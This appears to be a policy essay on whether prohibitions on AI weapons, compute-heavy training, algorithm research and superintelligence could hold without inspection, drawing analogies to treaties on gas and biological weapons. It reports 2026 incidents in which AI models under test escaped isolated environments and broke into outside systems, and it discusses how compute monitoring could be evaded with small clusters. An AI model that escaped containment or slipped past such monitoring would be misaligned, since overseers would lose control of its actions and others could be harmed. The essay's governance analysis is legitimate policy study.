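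Newer methods reduce the danger of editing embryos without changing the other objections, which makes it easier to test whether the norm is mainly a judgement about safety. If it is, it will weaken as the technique improves. One such method, base editing, changes a single letter of DNA. After two studies used it on early human embryos, the biologist Amander Clark told Hunt that she had considered editing embryos "a non-starter" six years earlier but now thought that it might become possible for treating disease. Other scientists warned that significant obstacles remain.

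Investors and founders are already interested in editing embryos. In June 2025 about 100 people met in Berkeley to discuss new reproductive technology, including ways to make children smarter and stronger, according to Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance*. The article names three start-ups that were considering embryo editing: Bootstrap Bio, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out, and one of them, Cathy Tie, started Origin Genomics. *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) reports that the new company hopes to show that the benefits of correcting disease-causing genes outweigh the risks. In May 2025 three organisations representing gene-therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing.

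Origin Genomics is openly arguing for the ban to be reconsidered, much as Poland openly left the mine treaty. A company that hopes to sell a medical treatment needs licensed clinics, insurance and patients who can find it, and a legal ban can deny it all of these without anyone inspecting its laboratory. The law therefore has some force even where the scientists' norm is weak. The ban would do less to stop a government, or a rich client with a private clinic, that wanted only a few edited children and had no need to advertise.

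## Which AI bans could hold without inspection

A ban on using a weapon can often hold without inspectors because the victims notice when someone breaks it. Many proposed AI bans lack this advantage. Some forbid a way of making decisions, which can't be identified from the harm to the victim. Others forbid computer work that harms nobody until much later, if at all.

The table sorts five proposed bans by how much of a breach an outsider would see. Nobody has measured the gains from a breach or the chances of detecting one, so the entries are rough judgements.

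| What the ban forbids | What an outsider would see | Gain from a breach | Chance of detecting the breach and naming the culprit | Could a victim retaliate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons that select targets unaided | The strike, but not whether a person approved it | High, especially where the enemy jams radio links | Low, though the strike itself is obvious | Yes, in kind, but it would not know when to start |
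| AI authority over nuclear launch | Nothing before a launch | Low for most governments | Very low | Only after a launch |
| AI-run cyberattacks | The damage, if the victim notices it | High, and cheap to obtain | Moderate for the attack, often after years; low for the AI's part in it | Yes, once it knows whom to blame |
| Very large training runs | Buildings, power lines and chip purchases | Very high | Fairly high for the site, much lower for what it computes | Rivals could resume their own training, perhaps too late |
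| Research into better algorithms | Almost nothing, unless someone publishes | High, but it builds up slowly | Very low | Rivals could resume their own research, if they found out |

### Weapons that choose their own targets

An autonomous weapon relies on its sensors and a stored target profile, so the person who activates it may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026).

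People under attack can't see whether a distant soldier ordered the strike or the weapon chose its target itself. A drone that receives no radio signal may be steering itself, but a soldier may also be flying it through an optical fibre, as soldiers do in Ukraine. A captured drone may contain target-recognition software without showing whether its crew had switched it on. In 2021 a UN panel reported that forces in Libya had used a Turkish drone, the Kargu-2, that could attack without a data link to its operator. Outsiders have never established whether it chose a target by itself.

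Landmines also attack without anyone's approval, but anyone who digs one up can tell what it is. A software update can turn a lawful drone into a forbidden one without changing its hardware. In the earlier inequality, p is therefore close to 1 for the strike but close to zero for the breach. An enemy that cannot tell whether a drone is lawful may also assume that the other side has already cheated, and stop complying itself.

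Inspectors would struggle too. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, points out that they would have to examine an army's targeting software, and the army would risk revealing how to defeat its weapons. This is a severe form of Coe and Vaynman's transparency–security trade-off. Dasdan also cites a forecast that Ukraine would make 4.5 million drones in 2025, far more than inspectors could open one by one.

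No treaty limited drones, so the growth of drone warfare in Ukraine did not test a ban, though he takes it as evidence that competition overwhelms attempts at governance. The war does show how much armies want these weapons, which is a good reason to expect a ban to be fragile.

### What the 2026 review conference decided

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that includes the protocol on blinding lasers. In 2023 the treaty's members told a group of government experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" (UNODA (2025)). The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript, but left open whether the instrument should be legally binding.

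The convention's Seventh Review Conference was supposed to decide the next step. Brazil and six other countries proposed starting negotiations on a rule book. About 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision.

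Early on 21 November the conference agreed to "elaborate" an instrument over the next two years, without committing anyone to binding limits. The experts may recommend that it become a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The new mandate goes a little further than the 2023 one, which let the experts draft only the elements of an instrument. Beatrice Fihn, who runs an advocacy group, called the agreement "pushing the can down the road for two more years" in Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

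The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest. Victims of a drone attack would know that it had targeted people, but not whether it had broken the ban, because a drone with a human pilot can also attack people. Making the ban binding would not solve this problem, because a binding treaty can lack inspectors, as the protocol on blinding laser weapons does.

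Delay also makes a ban harder to achieve, because armed forces are less willing to give up a weapon they already depend on. The ICRC says in *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* that autonomous weapons are already "a reality" and spreading fast. Activists quoted by the Los Angeles Times say drones have struck targets independently in some conflicts, though not yet on a wide scale.

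### Promises about nuclear launch

On 16 November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima. According to the White House, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They did not define human control or provide any way to check it, and their statement was not a treaty.

The United States, Britain and France had made a broader promise in 2022, to keep humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The Lima wording mentions only the decision, so a government could keep to it while software interpreted the radar warnings, ranked the options and left the president three minutes to choose.

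In February 2023 the US government included the broader nuclear promise in a draft declaration on military AI, but dropped it from the version other governments began to endorse that November. The declaration is voluntary and has no inspectors.

Outsiders cannot observe a government's nuclear launch procedure before it is used. In 1985 the Soviet Union began operating Perimeter, a system that let a small crew in a bunker order a retaliatory strike if sensors detected nuclear explosions and contact with the leadership was lost. The public learned of it only in the 1990s. Perimeter kept people in the chain of command, but the United States could not have told it apart from a version without them.

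A ban on giving AI authority over nuclear launch may hold without inspection, because few governments would gain much by breaking it. A leader who hands the decision to software gives up control of the country's most dangerous weapons and risks starting a nuclear war by mistake. The main temptation would come from the fear that led to the Soviet Perimeter system, that an enemy's first strike would kill everyone with authority to respond. Governments without this fear would keep the decision in human hands even if there were no treaty, but a promise from a government that has it offers little reassurance, because that government would have the strongest reason to break the promise and nobody could catch it.

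Inspection is hardly possible here, because an inspector who learned enough about a launch system to confirm that a human controlled it might also learn how to disable it.

### Cyberattacks

In 2015 a group of UN experts, including Americans, Russians and Chinese, agreed that states should not intentionally damage one another's critical infrastructure by computer in peacetime. On 23 December the General Assembly called on states to follow the group's recommendations. The same day, hackers cut power to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine. The United States did not charge Russian military intelligence officers over the attack until October 2020.

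The victims in that case knew at once that something was wrong, and investigators eventually named a culprit. Under a ban on AI-run attacks, investigators would also have to determine whether a person or a program had chosen each step, which is harder. Very fast or uninterrupted activity might suggest a program, but human hackers also use automated tools, and the records that would answer the question are on the attacker's computers.

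The 2015 rule avoids this question because it forbids the damage, whoever or whatever causes it. Governments that want a limit on AI in cyberwar that could hold without inspection would do better to ban all cyberattacks on hospitals and power grids than to ban the use of AI in cyberattacks. Such a rule would still be weakened by how long it takes to identify an attacker. It would also not cover spying, which leaves no visible damage and which most large states want to continue.

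### Whether anyone can check AI development

The last two bans in the table cover development. Dasdan calls AI development "fundamentally unverifiable" because developers can copy models instantly and train them in secret, and because testing for a dangerous ability requires building the system that the treaty is meant to prevent. His paper is a preliminary, single-author study written with help from AI systems.

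He considers AI harder to monitor than chemical and biological weapons, whose facilities he describes as observable. The Soviet biological programme does not fit this description well, since outsiders needed a defector to understand it. AI may therefore differ less from these weapons than he suggests, but that does not make a ban on AI more likely to hold.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews the argument that computing power is easier to control than data or algorithms because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable. Large training runs need physical sites that use a lot of electricity, and infrared images can reveal the heat of an undeclared data centre. Governments can restrict the sale of advanced chips, and engineers can count the operations that a run performs.

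Ansari, a computer engineer, is more cautious about what outsiders can infer from such signs. They can't tell AI training from climate simulation or other heavy computing by power use alone, and no published study has measured how often this method would produce false alarms. Software that also analyses network traffic and chip activity has identified training with 95 per cent accuracy, but only where the computers' owner cooperated. Researchers have not systematically tested it against owners who disguise their work.

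Even software that classifies computing jobs with 95 per cent accuracy may not be accurate enough. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 jobs are forbidden training runs, and that the software misclassifies 5 per cent of both forbidden and permitted jobs. It would flag 95 forbidden jobs and 495 permitted ones, so only about one alarm in six would be correct. Inspectors could investigate each alarm, but without them governments would have to choose between ignoring most alarms and making many false accusations.

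More reliable methods are further off. Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that the ones most needed for a treaty, such as meters built into chips, are the least mature. He cites an estimate that meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough.

Dasdan objects to restrictions on chips because better algorithms reduce the computing needed. He cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose efficient models surprised its competitors in early 2025. He does not deny that the restrictions could work for a time, and he concedes that specialised AI chips have few other uses.

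Ansari's timetable makes this objection more serious. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Suppose the computing needed for a given level of ability halves every eight months. After eight years, the longest estimate for chip meters, it would have halved 12 times, and a developer could match a 10²⁵-operation model with about 2.4 × 10²¹ operations, too few for a meter set to the old threshold to detect.

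The two sides partly answer different questions. Ansari asks how governments could check large computing sites, mostly with their owners' cooperation, and would settle for detecting tampering rather than fully preventing it. Dasdan asks whether such checks could stop a determined state permanently. Both can be right, in which case governments could check large training runs for some years but not indefinitely.

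### Research on a few chips

If better algorithms make limits on computing less effective, a lasting ban would also have to cover research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could check compliance with such a ban. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which advocates a halt to superintelligence, and he starts from the draft treaty he wrote with colleagues.

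Scher cites a study of the innovations behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half came from work that used less computing capacity than eight H100s, a common type of AI chip, or around 10²¹ operations in total. That total is a ten-thousandth of the EU threshold. A server with eight of these chips draws about 10 kilowatts, roughly as much as a fast home charger for an electric car. He considers clusters of this size "effectively undetectable".

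Other parts of the research are easier to see. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scale, so researchers need bigger clusters to find out which ones still work. Scher also estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier. As AI systems take over more of the research, watching those people will reveal less.

Scher lists 28 verification mechanisms, including automated review of an organisation's code, resident auditors, interviews and search warrants. One of the most useful would be reviewing training runs on large, known clusters for unfamiliar methods. A secret laboratory could still discover a new method, but it could not use it on those clusters without revealing it. Most of the mechanisms require the cooperation of the suspected organisation or its government, the main exceptions being intelligence gathering and whistleblowers.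 Scher thinks secret data centres are the most difficult problem and is uncertain how easy a research ban would be to verify.

### Which bans stay unchecked on either view

If Dasdan is right, no limit on AI development can rely on inspection for long. Inspectors could check very large training runs and some research if Ansari and Scher are right. Even then, inspection would help little with autonomous weapons or nuclear launch, because the software that guides a drone can run on a small chip inside it, and monitoring data centres would not reveal a launch procedure. Inspectors would also miss small experiments with algorithms.

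Governments without inspectors could still watch the construction of data centres, much as they counted battleships between the wars. This would make a limit on the size or number of sites easier to maintain than a ban on training, because a data centre looks the same from above whether it is serving customers or training a new model. Such a limit would also restrict ordinary commercial computing. The threat that rivals would start building again could deter a violator only if its head start did not give it a decisive lead, and the main worry about superintelligence is that a head start would give such a lead.

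A ban on algorithm research would have to rely mainly on people choosing to obey it. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would reduce work on frontier AI to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. The ban could stop much of the work at companies and universities without catching anyone, because companies need investors and academics need to publish. It would not restrain a government that ran its own laboratories, as the Soviet Union did with germ weapons.

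## Whether a taboo could hold back frontier AI or superintelligence

A ban on AI research that relies on voluntary compliance depends heavily on how strongly people feel about breaking it. If most scientists, investors and officials came to regard building superintelligence much as they now regard gassing a city, researchers would refuse the work, and colleagues who heard of a secret project would report it out of horror. A president who wanted such a project would have to find skilled people willing both to do the work and to keep quiet. The taboo could restrain work even in a laboratory that inspectors had never heard of, because the scientists there would know what they were building.

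A conviction like this raises the violator's own reluctance, which is s in the earlier inequality. When others have no chance of detecting a breach, that reluctance is the only restraint left.

### The call for a prohibition

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, released a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported developing it.

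The people who signed the call to prohibit superintelligence agree on little else. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and an adviser to the Pope. More than 50,000 people signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. Senior leaders of the major AI laboratories did not sign, according to AI News' *Coalition Calls for Ban on Superintelligent AI Development Amid Safety Fears*.

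The signatories also disagree about what the statement means. One, writing in Asia Times, called it an "unequivocal call for a global ban". The computer scientist Stuart Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore called the creation of superintelligent machines "immoral". A taboo would need many people to feel as Moore does. Russell's demand ends once developers adopt adequate safety measures, and the statement's conditions for lifting the prohibition are closer to his view than to Moore's.

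### What the polls measure

The institute published a poll at the same time. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports the answers of 2,000 American adults, who first read a description of "superhuman AI" as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks, with both enormous benefits and extreme risks. Thirty per cent said that nobody should ever develop such systems. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that another 34 per cent said developers should first confirm they could control the systems and make them safe. Transformer's publisher receives money from the institute.

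Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, said that 95 per cent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". The institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 5 per cent wanted development as quickly as possible, and he apparently subtracted that figure from 100. His total therefore includes undecided people and the roughly 11 per cent who would leave development to normal business processes.

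Only the 30 per cent who answered "never" hold anything like a taboo. Press and colleagues tested opinion on nuclear weapons by making the forbidden choice more attractive, but nobody has done the same with this group. Many of the others were weighing benefits against risks. Sixty-seven per cent of the sample called solving all major scientific challenges a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 64 per cent wanted developers to wait or stop, so at least 31 per cent (67 + 64 − 100) held both views.

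In the same poll, 67 per cent expected someone to build superhuman AI anyway. That expectation weakens a norm against building it, because people who think something is wrong but inevitable have less reason to give up a career or an investment over it.

Polls in 2026 also found large majorities for restraint, though their size depended on the question. In September, 68 per cent of likely voters supported a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. The same month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that very few Americans wanted to stop AI completely and that most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. Wanting to outpace China in AI is consistent with wanting to ban superintelligence only if the race stops at a limit that both countries recognise.

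### What the draft agreement relies on

In their draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scher and colleagues depend on verification rather than moral conviction. The preamble says that the treaty's stability "relies on the ability to verify the compliance of all Parties". They expect that without checks, the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips, so the treaty requires monitoring of any large group of AI chips.

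They cite the protocol on blinding lasers, which has no inspectors, as a precedent for banning a technology before it exists. But they write that a precedent shows only that governments can adopt a measure, not that it will work. They also find the protocol's wording too weak for their purpose, because it does not stop anyone from testing a blinding laser or making one by accident. Nobody knows where the point of no return for AI lies, so their draft also forbids activities that "materially advance" towards superintelligence.

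The laser precedent gives even weaker support for an uninspected ban, because armies had other ways to do what blinding lasers did. Scher and colleagues concede that governments do not yet have the political will for the agreement they drafted. It might need fewer inspectors if leaders came to share a horror of superintelligence, but Scher and colleagues did not design it for that case.

### No line as clear as "no gas"

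In his study of the Second World War, Legro rated norms by their specificity, durability and concordance. Specificity is a serious problem for a taboo on superintelligence, because even people who want to prohibit it define it differently. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is an American bill that would imprison some violators for up to 20 years. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar narrowed its definition of superintelligence within about three weeks. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes the first version, which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* dates to 3 September 2026. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes the narrower definition they presented on 23 September.

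| Where the definition appears | What counts as superintelligence |
|---|---|
| Statement of October 2025, as Hardin explains it | AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks |
| American bill, early September 2026 | AI that matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity |
| American bill, 23 September 2026 | AI that exceeds humans across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity |
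| Draft agreement by Scher and colleagues | AI that could plan and successfully carry out the destruction of humanity |

Under the bill's first definition, a prosecutor could have argued that companies were already selling superintelligence. The draft agreement has the narrowest definition, but nobody could be sure that a system met it until the destruction had happened.

AI becomes more capable gradually, and each new model differs only somewhat from the last one, which few people objected to, so a company could cross the line without anyone having decided to. This was less of a problem with poison gas, because a shell either contained gas or did not, and an officer had to decide to fire it.

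Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a system can do, but say that nobody can confidently predict a new system's abilities before training it. They would therefore forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations and presume that anyone who exceeds the limit without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. As precedent, they cite a 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

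A numerical limit on training computation is clear as a legal rule, but it makes a poor taboo. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone could download in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the proposed limit, and most of its users were not horrified. The limit would also have to fall as better algorithms reduced the computing needed, so the public would have to come to see a lower number as shocking each year.

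A rule against letting AI design its successors might stand out better. Casar says his bill targets "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build more advanced versions of themselves without human input. Such a rule forbids an activity, as "no gas" did, and most people can understand it. But by 2025 some large technology companies said that AI was writing a substantial part of their code. A programmer who approves AI-written code is still providing human input, so people would argue over how much input was enough.

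### Durability and concordance

Public unease about superintelligence has lasted for at least three years. In September 2023, 63 per cent of American voters said regulation should actively aim to prevent it, according to Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?*. But a durable norm also has to survive challenges. Meta and OpenAI have said openly that they intend to build superhuman AI, and so far they have faced mostly criticism as a consequence.

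Most governments that used gas after 1925 denied it, but AI companies openly tell investors and job applicants what they are trying to build. A taboo hardly exists yet among the people who could break it, judging by Price's test of how violators explain themselves.

Concordance is mixed. The proposed ban has support across party lines, including from 63 per cent of Republicans in the September 2026 poll. That month the leaders of more than 20 countries called for binding safety measures on advanced AI, according to Gulf News' *Trump brands global AI rules a 'globalist scheme' in UN address*. But they did not call for a prohibition, and neither the United States nor China joined them.

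Agreement also looks weak among people who build AI. In the 2025 poll, 52 per cent of respondents who worked in AI or machine learning supported unrestricted development, a higher share than in any other group the pollsters singled out. There were probably few such respondents, and even more of them supported heavy regulation, so some must have supported both. Still, the result gives little reason to think that most of these workers would refuse to help build superintelligence.

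### Prestige, disasters and dissenters

A taboo would have to overcome the rewards of building powerful AI. Frontier AI brings companies money and countries prestige, whereas a government that used gas in the 1930s won no admiration for it and did not sell it to the public. President Trump wrote "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" in September 2026, according to Mint's *‘Russia hoax’! Trump rejects ‘globalist scheme’ to control AI at UNGA speech*.

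Ordinary people also like using AI. Forty-six per cent of Americans in the 2025 poll used AI tools at least weekly. In October 2026, half said AI was good for them personally, although 57 per cent thought it bad for society, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. A taboo on frontier AI in general therefore looks very unlikely. A taboo on superintelligence would have to apply to a future product but not to the models that lead to it.

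Prestige can fade. Gas had admirers in the 1920s, but manufacturers who exaggerated its power ended up helping the campaign against it. AI executives may be doing the same. Sam Altman of OpenAI once called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". But a chemical company could give up war gas and still sell dyes, while an AI company would have to stop improving the product it depends on.

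Another objection is that superintelligence has not yet harmed anyone, whereas campaigners against gas could point to blinded soldiers and campaigners against nuclear weapons could point to Hiroshima. A stigma can form before a disaster, as the dislike of poison at The Hague in 1899 shows, but that stigma did not prevent gas warfare in 1915.

The accidents of 2026 may begin to create a stigma. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models being tested had escaped an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic and Meta reported break-ins by their own models, and Sanders's office used all these cases to argue for the ban. In October, 73 per cent of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking into secure computers, while 33 per cent saw a high risk of human extinction. But a break-in may mainly persuade people that companies should test their models more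 carefully, and an accident terrible enough to make superintelligence unthinkable might come too late for a taboo to help.

A state that won in secret might also escape punishment. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the leading Chinese company would catch up in around six months. With that lead, a state that cheated might still face strong rivals, so L in the inequality would not be zero. But they also think that AI systems able to do AI research could produce AI far beyond human ability within months or a few years. If it took only months, a six-month lead might be decisive, and fear of what rivals would do afterwards would not restrain states from cheating.

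A few dissenters could also defeat the taboo. When Italy used gas in Ethiopia, other countries could still refrain from using it on one another, so the norm kept much of its value. One superintelligence could remove the benefit of everyone else's restraint. Suppose 20 organisations could build it, and each had a 99 per cent chance of respecting the taboo in any given year. If their decisions were independent, there would be an 82 per cent chance (0.99²⁰) that all of them kept it for one year, but only a 13 per cent chance (0.99²⁰⁰) that they all kept it for ten. Assuming independence is too pessimistic, because a strong stigma would influence all of them at once. But suspicion that one organisation had started building it could lead several others to follow.

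### If builders expect to lose control

Self-interest might restrain leaders even if a taboo failed. A general who used gas expected to command the army afterwards, but someone who builds a superintelligence may not expect to control it. If building it would probably kill the builder, the gain g is negative, and even a leader without scruples should hold back.

How far this helps depends on the leader's estimate of the risk. Let r be the estimated chance of losing control, W the value of success and D the harm to the builder from failure. Building is then worth

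(1 − r)W − rD.

With W = 1 and D = 9, building is worthwhile if r is below 10 per cent. A leader who puts the risk at 20 per cent expects to lose 1 and refrains, while one who puts it at 2 per cent expects to gain 0.8 and goes ahead.

The cautious leader's restraint is not a taboo, because he is making the same calculation as the bold one and would start building once an adviser persuaded him that the risk had fallen to 5 per cent. A leader who held a taboo would still refuse.

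Experts and leaders disagree widely about the risk from AI. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10 to 25 per cent. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Trump compared warnings about the risk with what he called the "Russia hoax". If many people can build the same system, whoever is least worried in effect decides whether it gets built.

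Even a worried leader may build if he expects a rival to. Suppose the leader who sees a 20 per cent risk thinks that, if he abstains, a rival will build with probability q at the same risk. Suppose also that he would gain nothing from the rival's success. Abstaining is then worth −1.8q, because a rival's failure would kill him too. Building is worth −1, so he builds if q is above about 56 per cent. Elon Musk has given a similar reason for taking part, saying that the race would happen without him.

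The same reasoning can lead people in the industry to support a law rather than resign. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill while still employed there, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Scholz thought the most likely outcome of the current path was an "existential catastrophe". If he is right, his resignation alone would do little to prevent it, while a law could stop both his employer and its American competitors.

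### Pauses and resignations in 2026

Several voluntary pauses took place in 2026, although Dasdan had written in December 2025 that such pauses "fail to materialize". In August 2026 OpenAI said it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. It delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, when it restarted the run, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. Later that month, after further incidents, it announced a broader pause for its most capable models. It promised to resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported.

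Sanders's office had said in early September that no company had taken "meaningful steps" to back up its promises to pause. That is too harsh given OpenAI's first pause, although that pause lasted only two weeks. Anthropic would have been a stronger example. In February 2026 it dropped its pledge to halt development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Its restraint now depends on what rivals are doing, much like the worried leader's calculation above.

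The conditions for ending a pause help distinguish moral refusal from caution. OpenAI tied its wider pause to better safeguards, so it could end once those were in place. A company that thought building superintelligence was wrong would not resume even after fixing its security. The clearest evidence of a taboo would be a company giving up a system it believed to be both safe and profitable, and none of these pauses is an example of that.

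Some individuals have come closer to moral refusal. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accusing it and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives". Jonathan Richard Schwarz left Google DeepMind after seven years and turned down offers from other AI companies. They gave up well-paid work, which is better evidence of conviction than a signature. Coxon objected to companies imposing a deadly risk on people who had not agreed to it, so his reason was moral, though it depended on his estimate of the risk.

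Others with similar fears have stayed in their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, kept working there although he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at above 10 per cent. A researcher who believes that his company will go ahead regardless may think he can do more good by making its systems safer. For a taboo to work, people like Hubinger would have to see staying as complicity, but many of their colleagues now see it as responsible.

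### What Washington and Beijing have said

The American government has moved away from stigmatizing superintelligence. On 22 September 2026 Trump told the UN General Assembly that American documents would replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which he thought sounded better. "We will only encourage super intelligence," he said. He used the word as a compliment, so it carried no stigma for him. But his remarks do not prove that he wants to build what the October 2025 statement would prohibit. Common Dreams inferred that he did not know the word's technical meaning, and he may have been praising AI in general.

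His government has relied on voluntary measures. In June he signed an order creating a process for developers to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. In late September he announced that technology executives had signed what he called a "constitution" to police themselves. The White House accord covers internal controls and outside auditors, so companies could keep promises of that kind and still build superintelligence.

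Voters may be less enthusiastic than the president. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports an autumn poll in which 64 per cent of Americans, including about half of Republicans, said AI was developing too fast. But the Sanders–Casar bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

President Xi said in July that no single country should dominate AI, and he urged international cooperation. His argument is about who should share in the technology, and a government could make it while wanting superintelligence for itself. Before Trump and Xi met in Washington in September, their governments were discussing a channel for raising concerns about AI. It might help them contain an accident, but neither government would have to give up any research to use it.

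## Whether to adopt an AI ban before it can be inspected

Governments that want to prohibit some kinds of AI development can wait until they have a reliable way to check compliance, or they can ban first and hope that inspection follows. The Geneva Protocol's ban on gas warfare is the main precedent for banning first. Zanders argues that the Protocol made gas warfare illegitimate and so laid the foundation for the treaties that later banned chemical and biological weapons altogether.

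### From 1925 to the Chemical Weapons Convention

In 1920 the French delegate René Viviani told a League of Nations committee that nobody could prevent the use of gas without preventing its manufacture. Five years later governments banned its use anyway, in the Geneva Protocol, but Zanders recounts that delegates moved closer to Viviani's view during the talks. They realised that only a worldwide end to production would remove the threat for everyone, and they left that to a future disarmament conference. The League's later rule of judging a chemical by its purpose is now central to the definitions in the biological and chemical weapons conventions. The Protocol also supplied wording for the 1998 statute of the International Criminal Court, which made using gas a war crime.

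The Protocol did not lead to inspections by itself. The Biological Weapons Convention obliged its parties to keep negotiating about chemical weapons, but the Soviet Union long resisted the inspections that the United States wanted. In 1984 US Vice President George H. W. Bush presented a draft treaty that allowed inspections at short notice. The Soviet Union accepted mandatory challenge inspections only in 1987, under Gorbachev. In 1990 the two countries agreed to stop making chemical weapons and destroy most of their stocks.

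Iraq's gas attacks made the talks more urgent. In January 1989, 149 states met in Paris, reaffirmed the Protocol and called for a complete ban. That September, chemical companies met governments in Canberra and supported the treaty. The companies' help mattered because inspectors would have to enter their plants without exposing trade secrets. Negotiators finished the text in 1992.

Other treaties suggest that the thaw between Moscow and Washington mattered more than the earlier ban. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles provided for inspectors although no previous treaty had banned those missiles. The biological convention has no inspectors, even though it had a ban to build on and the same thaw took place. Still, the Protocol made the chemical negotiators' work easier, because states had already condemned chemical weapons and had a workable definition of them.

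AI negotiators would have less to build on than chemical weapons negotiators did. A rule based on purpose works for chlorine, which can be allowed in industry and banned as a weapon, but it may not work for superintelligence, which many people fear would do harm whatever its builders intended. Governments may also have less time than the 68 years that passed between the Geneva Protocol and the signing of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

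In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose the opposite order. They want a worldwide halt but consider it politically out of reach for now. Governments would first build an "Off Switch", meaning the monitoring, laws and institutions needed to stop dangerous development if they later decide to. Governments that disagree about a ban could still agree to build the Off Switch, though one that expects to win the race has little reason to help.

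### The case against banning first

An uninspected ban may restrain open societies more than closed ones. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that Chinese laboratories are probably much harder to infiltrate than American ones. Leading Chinese firms have close ties to a government that faces few limits on domestic surveillance, while security at American laboratories is lax. If the chance of detecting a breach is 0.5 in the United States and 0.05 in China, with δ = 0.9 and L = 1, the expected loss in the earlier inequality is 4.5 for the American government and 0.45 for the Chinese one, so a gain of 2 from breaking the ban would tempt only China.

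The best reply is that the same leaks already weaken the American position without a ban. If China can copy what American laboratories discover, American research speeds up Chinese research too, and the United States would lose less of its lead by stopping than it appears. This reply is weaker if American laboratories improve their security. Nuclear weapons also protected the United States while it kept the biological weapons ban and the Soviet Union cheated, and it might have no such protection if it fell far behind in AI.

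A ban may also give false assurance. Officials who take a rival's signature as evidence of compliance may spend less on monitoring that rival or preparing defences. Governments can guard against this by continuing to fund intelligence and defensive research, and a treaty gives them grounds to question a rival's compliance, as the United States did after the Sverdlovsk outbreak. Defensive research is harder to continue under an AI ban, because studying how to defend against a powerful system may require building one.

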